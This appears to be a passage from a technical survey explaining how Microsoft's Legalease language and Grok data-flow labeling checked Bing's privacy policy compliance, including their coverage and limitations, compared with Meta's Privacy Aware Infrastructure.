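The Bing encoding covers nine passages of the policy. For example, Microsoft promised to store search terms separately from account information that directly identifies the user, and the encoding forbids any store from holding both. Microsoft also promised to remove unique identifiers from search queries before sharing them. The encoding forbids sharing search queries, except for `SearchQuery:Scrubbed`.

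Two main DENY clauses were enough to encode Google's policy. One forbids sharing personal information outside the company, with exceptions for opt-in consent, for affiliates that process data on Google's behalf, and for legal requirements. The other forbids combining cookie data from DoubleClick, Google's advertising service, with personally identifiable information unless the user has opted in. This encoding tested the language but not Google's compliance, since the researchers ran their checker on Bing's systems, not Google's.

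Translating a policy into Legalease can lose some of its meaning. Microsoft promised not to use data from its Bing Bar Experience Improvement Program "to identify, contact or target advertising to you", but the corresponding clause forbids only `UseForPurpose Advertising`. Using the data to identify someone would not violate that clause unless Microsoft classified this as advertising. Similarly, Google's exception for legal requirements becomes the purpose `Legal`, and someone must still decide whether a particular disclosure is legally necessary. In the HIPAA work, that question would be a subjective atom and remain in the residual policy for an auditor. Legalease has no equivalent, so the label must contain the answer before the check begins.

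Legalease is also much weaker than Datta's earlier logics at expressing rules about time. It lacks their temporal operators and can refer to the past only through typestates. Bing's promise to remove IP addresses after six months becomes `DENY DataType IPAddress:Expired`. The clause omits the six-month limit, so Grok must determine when the data expires and add the tag. Legalease cannot express a duty to act later, such as HIPAA's directory opt-out. Sen and colleagues also left out promises about managing cookies and using secure communication channels, which fall outside the data systems they analyzed.

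Wang, Near and colleagues (2019) later extended Legalease to express conditions on the data's values. In *Data Capsule*, they replaced concept lattices with structures that can also represent numerical ranges, so a policy can, for example, require a program to exclude records of people below a certain age. They used the extended language to encode part of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, but left conditions such as "legitimate business purpose" to human auditors because they considered them almost impossible to formalize.

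## How Grok traced personal data through Bing's programs

A Legalease policy can ban the use of `IPAddress` in advertising, but Bing's existing code did not have these labels because developers chose their own column names, such as `ClientIP`. Sen and colleagues noted that data derived from IP addresses might be in thousands of data stores under different names, with several thousand programs producing or using it. Grok had to match these names to the policy's categories before the checker could evaluate any rule.

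The researchers could not ask developers to add all the labels, because any change affecting more than a few dozen developers required a new organizational process with training, code reviews and audits. Grok also had no access to the data itself. It therefore built its labels from logs and source code, and a few developers confirmed the most important ones.

### Why Bing's programs were easier to check

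The Bing system defines information flow by non-interference, a concept from computer security. If a policy bars a program from using certain data, that data must not affect the program's output. This rule is stricter than a ban on copying the data. A program that counts users by city might never output an IP address, but the addresses affect its counts if it uses them to locate people.

To test for non-interference, the system looks for a path through the data flow graph from the restricted data to the program. If the graph is complete and contains no such path, the data cannot affect the program. A path shows only that the data might affect the program, so the test can raise false alarms. In a language such as C or Java, there could be too many false alarms to manage, because data can spread by many indirect routes.

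Bing's developers wrote their data analysis programs in Scope, a language similar to SQL in which every step turns tables into other tables. Scope shares three helpful restrictions with Hive and Dremel, two other languages for analyzing very large datasets:

- There is no global state, so one part of a program cannot pass data to another through a shared variable.
- There are no loops that depend on the data. A preprocessor expands repetitive and conditional code in advance, which leaves a plain sequence of statements.
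- User-defined functions, the custom code that developers add, can use only the columns they receive and affect only the columns they return. They cannot open files.

If a program filters rows by the value in a column, its output reveals something about that column even if the program then drops the column. Grok therefore treats every column used in a filter as an input to the result.

### From ClientIP to EncryptedIP

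Sen and colleagues explain the labeling with a short script that looks for suspicious ad clicks. The script reads two files, one with the columns `GUID`, an identifier, and `ClientIP`, and the other with `GUID` and `UserAgent`, which describes the user's browser. It joins the files on `GUID` and keeps the rows that the function `MaybeFraud` flags based on `UserAgent`. It then encrypts `ClientIP` and saves the result as `EncryptedIP`.

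Grok starts with a log of every job on the computing cluster, the files each job read or wrote, and the people who uploaded or downloaded files. For this script, the log lists one job, two input files and one output file. Grok labels each file with its data store and each person with their role. It gives these labels high confidence because administrators record which directories belong to which store and only authenticated users can run jobs. Grok also labels the job with a purpose based on the role of the person who ran it, but gives that label low confidence because a person's role only roughly indicates what a job is for.

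Next, Grok compares the names in the source code with a list of patterns. `ClientIP` matches a pattern for IPAddress, `GUID` matches one for UniqueID, and `EncryptedIP` matches one for IPAddress:Encrypted. Grok assigns low confidence to all three labels.

The third stage adds column-level detail to the graph. The log records only that the job read a file of clicks, but the code shows which columns the job read and what it computed from them. Grok replaces each file with its columns, and each job with the columns of its individual expressions. The graph now has a route from `ClientIP` to `EncryptedIP`. Where the code calls a user-defined function, Grok assumes that every input affects every output. One job's output columns are another's input columns, so analyzing all the jobs produces a single graph of the whole pipeline.

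Grok then copies the DataType labels along the arrows. The label on `ClientIP` passes through the function `Encrypt`, whose name matches a pattern for encryption, and becomes IPAddress:Encrypted. The new label gets low confidence because the function's name is the only evidence that it encrypts anything. A copied label never replaces one with higher confidence. If the two have equal confidence, Grok uses the smallest category that contains both.

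Copying labels matters most for columns with uninformative names. If another job read `EncryptedIP` and saved it as `x7`, the new name would match no pattern, but Grok would still copy the label from `EncryptedIP` to `x7`.

Grok also uses the graph to assign the typestate `:Expired`. Developers had three ways to ensure data was deleted on time, but Grok's log showed only one of them. Grok traces each piece of data back to the day it first appeared, computes when it should be deleted, and adds the tag two weeks before that date. If a program then uses the data, auditors can ask the team whether it has arranged deletion by one of the other two methods.

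In the last stage, people check the labels. Grok finds groups of connected columns that have only low-confidence labels, then ranks the source code files by how many columns their groups contain. The researchers contacted the top-ranked file's author, corrected or confirmed its labels, and marked them as high confidence. Grok then spread the verified labels through the graph, and the researchers continued down the list until further checks brought little benefit.

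### A week of writing patterns

One person spent a full week reviewing about 150,000 distinct column and variable names from one day's jobs and writing the name patterns. The result was about 40 general patterns, such as any name containing "email", and about 400 exact names.

The general patterns mislabeled some columns. One labeled `emailResponseRate` as an email address, although the column held a decimal number. Requiring the right type of value removed that error but not a similar one for `emailProvider`, which held text, as an email address does. The researchers eventually added about 2,500 exact names for Grok to exclude.

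The researchers found some errors only by talking to developers. For example, a column called `entityEmail` contained business email addresses from public web pages, not personal ones. The team responsible for the column used this naming convention consistently, so the researchers added it to the exclusions. They reported that the finished list had high precision in a random sample of labels, but gave no figure.

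### Speed and coverage

On an average day, Grok processed 77,000 jobs from more than 7,000 users or other entities. The jobs contained 1.1 million unique lines of code, 21% of which changed from one day to the next, and involved 46 million table schemas and 32 million files. Building the column-level graph took 20 minutes. Labeling four weeks of data use and checking it against the policy took another 10 minutes. This was fast enough for privacy staff to test a proposed policy change against past activity before adopting it.

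Sen and colleagues measured coverage as the share of the graph's nodes with accurate DataType labels. In a simulation that relied on column names alone, coverage rose only in proportion to the share of names labeled correctly. But when labels were copied along the graph, correct labels for the largest 10% of connected groups were enough to cover 50% of the nodes. Manual verification then raised coverage to 60%, or about 28 million nodes a day. This took only 12 development teams, who checked an average of 18 nodes each, and annotations on 182 lines of code.

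This large gain from a small effort is the best evidence that a company can start such a system without labeling its code by hand. Verified labels spread to 60% of the nodes, and the other 40% had low-confidence labels or none. But the 60% doesn't measure how many violations the system catches.

### How much of compliance was automatic

The checker lists possible violations for people to investigate, starting with those based on high-confidence labels. According to Datta's slides, the nightly process narrowed more than 300,000 items of privacy-related data to more than 10,000 candidates for audit, and then to more than 1,000 audit items involving eight teams. Sen and colleagues said auditors' time was still the bottleneck. They were testing a scheme in which a few developers would label their own code in advance.

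The paper does not report how many real violations the system found. The researchers could not measure how many it missed because they had no set of columns whose correct labels were already known. They argued that the analysis errs on the side of caution and that labeling more of the graph should generally reduce errors. But the analysis is cautious only with data that already has a correct label, because an unlabeled column has no label to pass on. A sample query in Datta's slides also selects only high-confidence labels, so it would miss a violation involving a low-confidence one.

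Purpose is another weak point because many of the policy's promises depend on it. If an engineer on the abuse detection team used full IP addresses to test an advertising idea, Grok would label the job AbuseDetect, and a ban on advertising uses might not apply. Sen and colleagues acknowledged that they assumed the purpose labels were correct. They saw a separate problem in defining what it means to use data for a purpose, which Tschantz, Datta and Wing had partly addressed.

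The system also cannot detect when a program infers sensitive information from harmless data. A program might estimate someone's health from their purchases without reading any column labeled as health data. The researchers suggested putting data types in the same category when one can reasonably be inferred from the other. This would help only with inferences that someone had anticipated, and the broader categories would also restrict more harmless uses.

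Developers who want to evade the check can give a column a misleading name, add a false annotation, or call a function `Encrypt` when it doesn't encrypt anything. Sen and colleagues conceded that their guarantees against such behavior were weak. They expected independent annotations from several developers, combined with the data flow analysis, to expose more false labels over time. Their system is therefore better suited to finding honest mistakes than deliberate violations.

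Outside researchers reached a similar view. *Shai* (2018), which presents a system for enforcing data policies, describes Grok as a way to detect bugs and misconfigurations rather than strictly enforce rules, but credits it with showing that policy checking can scale to a production pipeline. In *Data Capsule*, Wang and colleagues objected that Grok does not adapt well to systems that process data differently from Bing's. Grok has this limitation because its analysis depends on the restrictions in languages like Scope.

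### Reading logs and reading code

The 2011 reduce algorithm and the Bing system have complementary strengths. Reduce can check rules about time, such as a 30-day deadline, that Legalease mostly cannot express. But an audit log usually shows only direct transfers of data. It might show that a program read a file of IP addresses and later wrote a report, but not whether the addresses influenced the report. Analyzing the program's code can determine whether they did, or at least rule it out.

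Code analysis also has drawbacks. *Picachv* (2025), which presents another system for enforcing policies on data use, notes that checking code in advance adds little running time but raises more false alarms than checking programs as they run. Code analysis also can't detect when a nurse opens a patient's file out of curiosity, because the software works the same way whatever the nurse's motive. It can be combined with log analysis, and Grok already depends on logs to find out which programs ran and who ran them.

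### Later use at Microsoft

Sen and colleagues had run the system in Bing for more than a year when the 2014 paper appeared. The latest public confirmation of its use appears to be the abstract for a December 2015 talk by Datta, in *Privacy and Fairness through Accountability*. The abstract describes the tool, under the name ScopeScan, as running on Microsoft's production system and checking Bing's data pipeline daily.

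It is unclear whether Microsoft later kept, replaced or abandoned the Bing checker. *The Cosmos Big Data Platform at Microsoft* (Power, Patel and colleagues, 2021) lists compliance among the areas where the company planned to improve its main platform for large-scale data processing, but that does not settle what happened to the checker.

### Meta's Privacy Aware Infrastructure

Meta has described a more recent system, Privacy Aware Infrastructure, in a series of engineering posts. Like the Bing system, it labels data, traces where the data goes and compares the result with policy. Similar problems could have led both companies to similar designs. Meta presents its system as the successor to its own earlier methods, which combined access checks with data tracing but still required staff to audit many individual datasets (Meta, 2024).

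The main difference is that Meta's system can stop a violation before it happens, while the Bing system ran nightly, after the jobs had finished. In a July post, Meta (2025) described Policy Zones, the component that enforces limits on what data may be used for. When someone submits a database query, Policy Zones analyzes which data it would read and write. If the source has a label such as `MESSAGING_DATA`, Policy Zones blocks the query unless the destination has the same label and the label allows the query's purpose. Meta reported that Policy Zones analyzes tens of millions of data flows a day.

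Blocking makes false alarms a bigger problem, because they interrupt people's work. Meta found that restrictive labels tended to spread to data that was no longer sensitive, a problem it calls label creep. It introduced a procedure for removing these labels, in some cases after expert review. Meta also abandoned an early policy language that could express complicated rules, because engineers struggled to understand why the system had blocked them. It now uses simple labels with no hierarchy, whereas Legalease relies on nested exceptions and ordered categories.

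Meta traces data through more kinds of software than Grok did. In a January post, Meta (2025) explained that it analyzes code and also samples data as programs run, comparing each program's inputs with its outputs. If a user enters "Buddhist" and the same word appears in a log, Meta has strong evidence of a flow. If the program records only the number of religions entered, the values no longer match, and the possible flow goes to a human reviewer. Jha and Aydin (2026), in *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis*, reported that Meta's graph of data flows has billions of edges. Even so, Meta acknowledged in the July post that it could not fully trace some programs written in general-purpose languages, and that it still kept restricted data physically separate for these.

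Labeling has remained difficult. In April, Meta (2025) reported that scanning data for patterns produced too many false matches. A 64-bit integer, for example, could be a time or a user's ID. Meta therefore asks developers to label data when they create it, and uses automated classifiers to suggest and check the labels. This required years of investment and work by thousands of engineers, while a team of five started the Bing system. The projects differ greatly in scope, but the contrast suggests that covering a whole company takes far more work than covering a single data pipeline. Liao, Thipireddy and Weitzner (2025), in *Data Traceability for Privacy Alignment*, cited an estimate from a leaked Facebook memo that fully tracking the company's internal use of personal data would take five years and hundreds of person-years of programming.

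Meta's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026) gives an example much like `emailResponseRate`. A column called `age` might contain a person's age or specify how long to keep a temporary file. In the classification system the post describes, fixed rules settle about 85% of requests, and a language model handles the rest, which are unfamiliar or ambiguous. Meta tests the results against labels that people have reviewed, the kind of ground truth the Bing researchers lacked. The tests showed that one classifier had high overall accuracy because it labeled almost everything as non-sensitive, but missed many examples of a rare sensitive category. The post does not give error rates for the whole system.
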